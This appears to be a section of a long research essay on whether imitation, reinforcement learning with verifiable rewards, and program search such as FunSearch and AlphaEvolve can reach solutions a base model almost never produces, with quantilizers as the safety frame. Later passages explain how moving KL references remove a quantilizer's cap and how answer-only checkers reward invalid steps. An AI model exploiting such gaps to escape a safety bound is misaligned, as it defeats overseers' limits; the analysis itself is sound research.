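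A quantilizer would look for good games rather than typical ones. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on games by players rated no higher than 1000 and compared its moves with those rated highest by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Their games averaged about 38 moves. The next table extends their results to a whole game, again assuming independence.

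| Standard for every move | Chance per move | Chance over 38 moves | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 1 in 3 × 10²⁴ | 81.5 |
| One of its top three | 44.0% | 1 in 35 trillion | 45.0 |
| One of its top five | 56.3% | 1 in 3 billion | 31.5 |

The 50-bit difference between the first and last rows comes entirely from accepting more moves. If the task is only to beat the opponent, the solution set is much larger still. Zhang and colleagues had the model play Stockfish at its weakest setting, and Stockfish estimated the model's average chance of winning at 38%, so that goal needs hardly any selection.

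Beating a superhuman opponent is harder, but perhaps less improbable than one would infer from the exact-move figures. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, notes that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 (10.7 bits). The formula may well be inaccurate for such a large gap, and Beheim expects people to lose every game.

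### Endgames that people cannot follow

Chess endgames provide a more extreme case. An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play from every position with a small number of pieces. Programmers build it backwards from checkmate, without using human games. They mark every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force a marked one, and repeat until they find no more.

Some forced wins in chess with seven pieces on the board take more than 500 moves, if you ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands the moves in a shorter win of this kind no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

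A model that gives every legal move some probability has the whole win in its support. Whether it would produce the win in practice depends on how often it stays on a winning path. At 99% per move, it would stay on one for 500 moves about once in 150 attempts. At 90%, the chance falls to about one in 10²³, and at 50% to about one in 10¹⁵⁰. The true rate would vary from move to move, since some positions have many winning moves and others only one.

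A long tablebase win is much better evidence than move 37 that some solutions are practically out of reach of imitation. Such a win can be out of reach even if not every move is strange to people, because it can require hundreds of fairly ordinary choices without a serious mistake. Choosing well at each step, instead of sampling whole games, can overcome that difficulty.

### When an imitator outplays the people it imitates

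Models trained only on human games can sometimes play better than any player in the data. Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models, each on games by players below a different rating limit. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time and never received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

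At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

Low temperature works like a vote. Suppose ten players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of many different mistakes. The best move is still the most common one, so a model that always plays the most probable move will play it every time. This fails if most of the players share a mistake, because low temperature then makes the model repeat it more reliably.

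At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces the mixture of players. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact model of the mixture can't outperform the best player in it if each player contributes equally in every position. In the experiments, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Most of the improvement probably comes from avoiding a few serious blunders.

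The researchers think the third model failed to improve because its data was less varied. In common positions, the players' choices did become more uniform as the rating limit rose. This evidence is only suggestive because there were just three models.

This kind of improvement would make move 37 harder to find. If the most likely human move had a probability of 40%, it was 4,000 times as likely as move 37. A temperature of 0.5 squares that ratio, to 16 million. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

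Programs that go much further beyond human play have changed the base distribution. AlphaGo Zero, for example, started from random play and used no human games. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, it won 89 to 11 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top player. Ke said after his defeat that no human had touched the edge of the truth of Go.

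The same division exists in current chess systems. Monroe and colleagues trained a network design on human games to produce Maia-3, which is more accurate than any earlier human-like model. They also trained the same design on games that the chess program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. That version added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The strongest play comes from a base distribution with no human games in it.

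### How human play changed

Human-like priors can also change because people learn from machines. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They found that after superhuman programs arrived, players made better decisions and more often chose moves that nobody had played before. New moves also became more closely associated with good decisions.

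A natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* gives stronger evidence than the timing alone that the programs improved human play. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while players who had access did. The same review cites research that found no great change in the quality of play until early 2017, when a free program of this type appeared. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players.

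Beheim's study of 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024, found a smaller effect on openings. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the early 1930s had invented many. These results don't conflict with Shin and colleagues' results, because a player can open conventionally and still make an unusual choice at move 37. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement had long been growing and rose steeply after 2017.

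A move's probability under a human-like prior therefore depends on when the human games were played. A model trained on games from 2024 would probably give many of AlphaGo's ideas a higher probability than the model DeepMind used in 2016. A quantilizer's guarantee also requires the human record to be evidence about an action's hidden drawbacks. The record provided no such evidence for these ideas in 2016, but it now provides some because people have tried them and seen the results.

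In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up this kind of learning. AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also taught itself chess. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that explained why it preferred one plan to another. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn it and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

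Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted chess puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles of the same kinds. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
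| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They had only four participants, some puzzles may have been harder than others, and the first round may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves.

The scores before study are more relevant to a human-like prior. The researchers had selected these ideas as knowledge that machines have and people lack, yet the grandmasters already found AlphaZero's answer a quarter of the time, which corresponds to only 2 bits. The first grandmaster's score of zero is consistent with a success rate as high as 22%. A strong player can have a good chance of finding an idea that is new to human theory, given a position where it works and enough time to think.

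## Reinforcement learning on language models: does training reach answers the base model never gives?

AlphaGo Zero surpassed human play by learning from its own games. Developers now train language models in a similar way through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The trained model usually solves many more problems on its first try than the base model it started from. Researchers disagree about whether training lets a model find solutions that were out of its reach or only makes it give reliably what it used to give occasionally. If the second view is right, a quantilizer could find the same solutions by drawing more samples from the base model.

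### How a model learns from checked answers

The most common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each problem. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. With four correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare in its group.

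If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems, where learning is most needed, therefore contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 5,500 tries. If training samples 16 answers each time the problem comes up, a group contains a success about 0.3% of the time, so the problem would have to come up about 340 times, on average, before the model learned anything from it. But if the training set has 10,000 problems this hard, one pass through them yields about 29 successes, and what the model learns from those may help with the others.

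Many developers also subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model near the base model. With a typical weight of 0.001 per nat, the best policy still multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, so almost any solution could become nearly certain. In practice, though, training can't reinforce a correct answer until the model produces one.

### What a long run of failures proves

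Researchers test a model's limits with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Averaged over a set of problems, pass@k is the expected share that the model solves within k tries.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 3% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

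A model that never solves a problem in n tries may still have a positive chance of solving it. If that chance is p, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Tries without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 128 | 1 in 43 |
| 256 | 1 in 86 |
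| 1,024 | 1 in 340 |
| 2,048 | 1 in 680 |
| 8,192 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 16,384 | 1 in 5,500 |

The last row gives the largest number of tries in any of the experiments below. With a perfect scoring function, a quantilizer needs about 11 bits of selection for an even chance at a solution with a probability of 1 in 5,500. So even that many failures don't prove that a solution is out of a quantilizer's reach.

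*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu et al.) uses "empirical support" for the set of questions that a model solves at least once in a fixed number of tries. The set depends partly on luck, because a model that solves a question once in 1,024 tries on average may still fail it in all 1,024.

A correct final answer can also be luck. Answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of answering a given question correctly within 1,024 tries and a 99.97% chance within 8,192.

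### Evidence that training narrows what a model can solve

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell steadily.

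To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, with at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The same was true of 5 out of 6 problems on AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case.

Yue and colleagues also measured how improbable the trained model's answers were under the base model, using perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. For two AIME problems, the perplexities were as low as those of the base model's more typical answers. They conclude that the reasoning was already present in the base distribution. But an average over tokens can hide a few very improbable steps. The 1,000-token solution in the earlier example, with its ten improbable key tokens, would take about 10⁴⁰ samples to find, yet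 its perplexity is only 1.22, compared with 1.11 for a text of only ordinary tokens.

The result depended little on the reinforcement learning method. With all six algorithms, pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, and sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped only slightly. By contrast, a model trained to imitate long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, scored well above its base model across the whole range of k.

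Wu and colleagues went further by tracking individual questions. They allowed up to 8,192 tries per math question and up to 2,048 per question in other subjects, including science, facts and programming. The last row of the table covers only math, with 256 tries.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
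| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some of these changes are luck. If both models solve a question once in n tries on average, then after n tries each, the question has about a 23% chance of counting as gained and the same chance of counting as lost. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it is very unlikely to explain a split of 48 to 175.

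A drop in lucky guesses may explain part of the loss. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's final answers became much less varied after training, and a model that gives fewer different answers is less likely to hit the right one by chance. Guessing can't explain the losses in programming, though, because a program has to pass a series of tests. Across three programming benchmarks, ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained 16 problems and lost 37.

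The same models improved greatly on questions the base model could already solve with enough tries. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time on the first try, compared with 12% for the base model, but with 2,048 tries both solved every question. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of questions on the first try and the base model 4%. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved more than ProRL, 40% compared with 30%.

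### Evidence that training can widen it

ProRL was first presented as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Its developers trained a small model for an unusually long time and reported in 2025 that it could then solve some problems the base model missed even with extensive sampling. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*. Wu and colleagues' tests in that paper support the ProRL claim for certain tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, including one that requires coloring a graph with 20 points, ProRL-1.5B-v1 kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of tries they tested.

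ProRL had trained on these kinds of puzzles and had learned the expected answer format, while the base model often used another one. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more formats, and ProRL still led on the three puzzles. But of the 48 questions that the second ProRL model gained, 39 were outside mathematics. The base model had at most 2,048 tries at each of these, so its true success rate on any one of them could have been as high as 1 in 680.

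#### New procedures made from familiar steps

Nobody can be sure what an ordinary language model's training text contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a small language with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into certain strings, and those strings can contract back into the letter. For example, if b expands into "fe", then "feqt" contracts to "bqt". They trained a network from scratch on random chains of single steps.

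The test was to contract a long string to a single letter in no more than 256 tokens. A solution that takes one step at a time fits within the limit only at the easiest of five levels, so at the other four the network has to find a shorter way. It gets a reward of 1 if its output has the right format and ends with the right letter, even if some steps break the rules of the language.

Before reinforcement learning, the network had 1,024 tries at each of 16 problems per level. It solved 62.5% of the problems at level 1, 18.75% at level 2, 6.25% at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. It failed all 32,768 tries at those last two levels, so its average success rate there was probably below 1 in 11,000. After training, it could solve such problems within 16 tries. The training used only levels 1 to 3, so it didn't require any success at levels 4 and 5.

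Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step of the solutions. At first the network became better at single contractions. Later it began to merge several valid contractions into one step, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" when "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a". These merged steps became more common than single ones after about 12,500 rounds of training, and the network reused many of them on new problems.

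A simpler method, which trains the network only to imitate its own successful answers, led to faster improvement at first but then stalled. The network also learned many invalid steps. Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the successes and both failures. Imitation copies the step along with the rest of the successful answer. GRPO makes the step less likely because it appears in only 50% of successes but 100% of failures.

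The researchers repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and taught the model to remove one gate at a time. The model then rarely solved any of 160 circuits whose ordinary solutions exceeded a 128-token limit, even with 1,024 tries. After GRPO, it solved 57 of them with 16 tries. It had learned two shortcuts that training required, and it applied them correctly on all 42 test circuits where they were useful. It also applied a third, similar shortcut on 7 of 9 circuits, though this shortcut was neither shown nor required in training. It never used a shortcut with a different structure that would have been useful on 11 circuits.

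This is good evidence that training can create procedures that the starting model almost never produced. But the problems were hard because of the token limit. The starting models could already do all the necessary steps and might have solved many of the problems with more tokens. Training had to find a shorter way to express a familiar solution, which is a smaller change than a new physical theory.

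#### When knowing the steps is not enough

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. The first skill moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, so 47120 becomes 71204. The second adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 71204 becomes 01204. Each problem required two to four of these operations, including at least one of each kind.

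Qu trained three small models on each of the two operations separately, and also trained some versions on 100 examples of the operations combined. All versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table shows their results on 150 new problems.

| Model and preparation | 1 try, before | 64 tries, before | 1 try, after | 64 tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, separate skills | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
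| Qwen2.5-1.5B, separate skills | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, separate skills | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, plus 100 combinations | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B, plus 100 combinations | 54.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |

All three models performed the separate operations almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing because they never produced a complete solution. Gemma was able to learn because it already had a small chance of producing one, even though its test results in the table were zero before reinforcement learning. Qu checked Gemma's training problems and found that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 tries each. If it solved each of those six once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, all 9,600 tries on the test problems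 would fail about 64% of the time.

Qu sorts problems into three kinds on this basis. If a model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can amplify them. If it has the skills but almost never combines them, it may first need a few examples that combine them. If it lacks a skill, it may need to learn that skill from other data. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring separate skills improves predictions beyond what counting complete solutions achieves.

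#### A few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues supplied missing successes in a similar way. They gave a model 256 tries at each training problem and picked 20 problems close to its limits, 10 that it solved only after many tries and 10 that it never solved. A teacher wrote solutions to these 20, and the model learned from them before GRPO. The researchers repeated the process three times.

Across five models and three sets of math problems, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 questions that the base models had failed in 256 tries. Cai and colleagues' totals imply that the trained models also lost 38 questions that the base models had solved. These gains and losses are almost the reverse of the pattern in Wu and colleagues' table.

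The comparison probably overstates the method's gain, because some of the base scores are surprisingly low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, solved 16.7% of AIME 2024 questions in 256 tries. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 83.3% in the same number of tries. Cai and colleagues' settings may have penalized long answers or unexpected formats, so part of the gain could come from learning to meet those requirements. Some of it could also come from ordinary imitation of the teacher.

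#### Changes during training

The answer may also depend on when in training researchers measure it. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model directly after pretraining, without showing it any worked reasoning. Early in training, pass@1024 rose along with pass@1. Later, pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept rising, reaching 89.1% on AIME 2024. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening. They also believe that reinforcement learning can't supply a mathematical concept or proof technique that is missing from the pretraining data.

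*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes the reverse order, in which early training may narrow a model's range and prolonged training widens it. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training, and their measurements fit Ring-Zero somewhat better. On two of six benchmarks, the model gained more questions than it lost at some intermediate stages, but it had a net loss on both by the end. On a set of olympiad problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. These runs differed in model size, data and length, so the order may not be the same in all of them.

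### How a negligible answer becomes common

These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the initial model from the model that generates later answers, which changes with each update. A correct answer that appears once becomes more likely to appear again, and each further success raises its probability more.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, observed this with factual questions that models had to answer without reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy by a relative 27% or so. The base model had failed to answer about 18% of the training data correctly in 128 tries, and training on those questions alone achieved about 83% of the full improvement. Some of the correct answers turned up later by chance, and training then made them common. With 256 tries, the base model could usually produce the facts that the trained model had learned to recall, so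 Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly made existing knowledge easier to reach.

Training on only one problem takes as many samples to reach a first success as Best-of-N does, even though training changes the model's distribution. Any reduction in that number comes from what the model learns on other problems.

Suppose a hard problem needs two independent ideas, each with a probability of one in 100,000. The base model solves it once in 10 billion tries. Suppose also that each idea alone solves an easier problem. A trainer can find a first success on both easier problems with about 200,000 samples in total. If training then raises the probability of each idea to one half wherever it is useful, the model solves the hard problem once in four tries. Program search also builds on earlier successes, but it doesn't need to change the model's weights.

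Something like this happened in the invented language, where the network learned merged steps on easier levels and used them on harder ones. This transfer requires easier problems with checkable answers, and a model that can identify where else an idea applies. It can be limited, as with the logic circuits, where the model extended its shortcuts to a similar structure but not to a different one.

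Training does not change the support of the model's full distribution, because softmax gives every permitted text a positive probability both before and after. The distribution that researchers sample from may be narrower. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used top-p sampling at 0.95, so any solution that needed a token the sampler had removed had a probability of exactly zero, however many samples they drew. Training can raise that token's probability enough for the sampler to keep it, so a solution can enter the support of the truncated distribution even though it was always in the support of the full one.

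### What coverage theory adds

Coverage, the probability that a base model gives to good answers, limits both Best-of-N and training. If a method learns only by sampling answers to one problem and receiving a reward of 0 or 1, then until it samples a correct answer, the rewards are the same as if no solution existed. The method could still use the failures to avoid repeating wrong answers, but GRPO doesn't do this when every answer in the group is wrong.

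Average prediction quality is a poor guide to coverage. Suppose two models are tested on 100 problems. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance per try of solving each problem. The second has a 1 in 10 chance on half of the problems and a 1 in 100,000 chance on the rest. Both have the same average log probability of success, but with 10,000 tries per problem, the first solves practically all the problems and the second solves about 55%. Qu notes that *The Coverage Principle* looks at coverage as well as average loss for this reason. Qu also cites theoretical work by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, who found that the base model's coverage affects how efficiently a learner can explore.

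These limits hold for a problem studied in isolation, so they don't rule out the results from the invented language, where successes on easier problems raised the success rate on harder ones before the network had tried them. To apply the theory to a full training run, we would have to know how much each success changes the probability of solving every other problem, and nobody can yet predict that for a large model.

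### A base distribution that keeps moving

Unlike a quantilizer with its fixed base distribution, RLVR has no cap on how much more likely it can make an outcome. Training raised Gemma's success rate about 10,000-fold, from about 1 in 21,000 to 48%, and more training could have raised it further.

A KL penalty doesn't restore the cap if the reference model changes during training. Tang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, and they dropped the penalty in a later stage. If each of nine successive references allowed 10 bits of selection, the final model could be 90 bits from the original, far beyond what anyone could reach by sampling from the original.

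A developer could still apply a quantilizer to the trained model, but the guarantee would be relative to that model's ordinary behaviour, and no human record shows how harmful that behaviour is. Checking the final answer doesn't provide this information. In the invented language, solutions with invalid steps still earned the reward if the last letter was right, and the network that imitated its own successes learned many of those invalid steps.

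Several of the base models were already far from a human-like prior. ProRL started from a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues started from a model of this kind in one of their programming comparisons, and Cai and colleagues did so for one of their five models. Even if such a model can solve a problem in a few thousand tries, a model of human writing might not. Ring-Zero and Yue and colleagues' main math comparisons are more informative here because they started from models that had only been pretrained.

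Nearly all the benchmark questions also have known answers, because the checker needs one to compare with the model's answer. When a base model fails one of these questions 8,192 times, the solution is rare under that model but still within human ability. To find solutions that people had not produced, we have to look at problems that were still open when an AI system solved them.

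## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: reaching an improbable result through probable steps

One such problem is to find the largest cap set, a collection of points with no three in a line. Each point has n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around at the edges. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, where there are 6,561 points, the largest known cap set had 496 until 2023, when Google DeepMind's FunSearch system found one with 512. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues say they believe this was the first scientific discovery made with a large language model.

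FunSearch doesn't retrain its language model. It changes the prompt, so that each new attempt starts from the best earlier ones.

### The loop

The researchers wrote a checker and a short program that builds a cap set greedily. The program sorts all the points by priority and adds each one in turn unless it would complete a line. FunSearch rewrites only the function that sets the priorities. At first, this function gives every point the same priority.

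In each round, the system picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, and the language model writes the next version. The checker runs the new function, discards it if it fails, and otherwise scores it by the size of the cap set it produces. The system stores the scored function for later prompts. To preserve variety, it keeps several separate populations and periodically replaces the programs in the worse half with copies of good programs from the others.

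The base distribution was Codey, a Google model further trained on a large body of code, so it was fairly close to a human-like prior for programmers. Searching for a program also made a solution much easier to find. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that there are around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possible answers in eight dimensions, but the priority function is at most 10 to 20 lines long. As with the ideal imitator, an object with a short description can be far more probable than its size suggests.

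Even so, only 4 of 140 experiments found a set of 512. If each experiment drew about a million samples, that is one success per 35 million samples.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* tests which parts of the system matter. The task was to find a collection of 3,003 vectors that specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones.

| Version of the system | Runs that found the full collection |
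|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single population | 0 of 5 |
| The starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No greedy program to build on | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

The fourth row gives the results for plain repeated sampling. All five runs failed, each after generating up to about 2.5 million programs, which puts the probability of success below about one in 4 million per sample. But FunSearch succeeded only about once in 6 million samples, so the counts alone don't show that its loop was better. The average size of the best collection found is stronger evidence, because it was clearly lower without the evolving prompts.

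The random edits are a kind of smoothing that uses no knowledge of how people write code. After more than 50 million programs, none of the runs that used them had come within 240 vectors of the full collection. An experiment with 2 million language model samples would cost an estimated $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per sample.

Nobody seems to have published the probability that Codey gives to the winning cap-set function when it sees only the starting prompt.

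### From AlphaEvolve to teams of agents

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with stronger models and can rewrite whole files of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that thousands of samples are enough, whereas FunSearch used millions.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and for 56 years nobody had beaten it for real or complex numbers with a method that also works on larger matrices cut into blocks. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets 47 or fewer as the next target.

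AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by making 15 successive changes to a program that searches for such methods numerically. The score depended on the fewest multiplications the program achieved and how often it did so from different random starts. A change that only made the program reach 49 more reliably therefore counted as progress.

On a separate set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Novikov and colleagues also tested a version that gave the model the same initial program every time. With the same amount of computation, this version did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

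According to Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*, AlphaEvolve has also raised the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers by one each. These numbers measure how large a network can be before certain patterns become unavoidable. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) note in an update that Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026.

By November 2026, Google DeepMind was running the loop with teams of agents. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes agents that design quantum circuits and prove them correct in Lean, a proof-checking language. The teams share verified solutions, partial results and dead ends on a wiki. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that the agents used Gemini 4 and the teams conferred every four hours. They gradually improved a circuit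 for studying nuclear fusion, reducing the number of qubits times the number of resource-intensive operations by a factor of 11.8. Since the qubits fell from 5,650 to 4,338, the operations must have fallen about ninefold.

### Why small steps are cheaper

Suppose a result needs ten changes to a program, and the model proposes the right change one time in a thousand at each stage. If the checker can detect each right change, the search needs about 1,000 proposals per stage, or 10,000 in total. If the checker can detect only the finished result, the model has to make all ten changes in one draw. Assuming the changes are independent, their probabilities multiply to one in 10³⁰, so the search needs about 10³⁰ samples.

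The total of 10,000 proposals is an average. A search limited to 1,000 proposals per stage would find the right change 63% of the time at each stage and complete all ten stages only about 1% of the time. With 5,000 proposals per stage, or 50,000 in total, it would complete all ten about 93% of the time.

Real searches often take fewer steps. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) traced 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, with 100 rounds each. The chain from the starting program to the best final program had a median of six steps on mathematical tasks and four on programming tasks. Most of the other rounds went into dead branches. A search that divided 100 proposals evenly among six steps could make a result up to about 21 million times as likely (24 bits), compared with at most 100 times as likely (under 7 bits) for a single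 round of Best-of-100.

Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the prompts behind 36 improvements, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the median score was 76% of the original. So once the search had reached the right prompt, much of the improvement was easy to get. Many late steps only adjusted constants. In 13 of 15 cases, ordinary numerical tuning of one intermediate program, with 24 tries, matched or beat the run's final result.

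### When the saving fails

The ten-step search takes little compute only if the checker's score improves after each correct step. The next table shows how much compute the search takes if several correct changes have to occur together before the score improves.

| When the score improves | Average samples |
|---|---|
| After every change | 10,000 |
| After every second change | 5 million |
| After every fifth change | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
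| Only after all ten | 10³⁰ |

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve did best when it could gradually improve a smooth score, and sometimes struggled otherwise. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the cylinders that touch gives no credit for a near miss, so the researchers used a score based on distances, and the search became faster and more successful.

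Designing such a score can take a lot of human work. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Each step also has to be probable enough to sample in practice. If nine of the ten changes each have a probability of one in a thousand and the tenth has a probability of one in a trillion, the search needs about a trillion samples, however well the checker scores the rest. And if a necessary change lowers the score at first, the system may discard it before a later change makes it useful. Keeping separate populations reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

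Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken too much time and effort. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that require deep new insights. Such problems may require at least one step that is very improbable from every earlier program, or may offer no partial result that a checker can reward.

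### Impossible steps and new prompts

A search can't produce a result, however many rounds it runs, if a necessary step has probability zero in every context it reaches. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability in an untruncated language model, but researchers can still rule out steps when they set up a task. FunSearch, for instance, gives zero probability to any program that isn't greedy. This restriction doesn't exclude any cap sets, because a priority function can always rank the points of a chosen set first.

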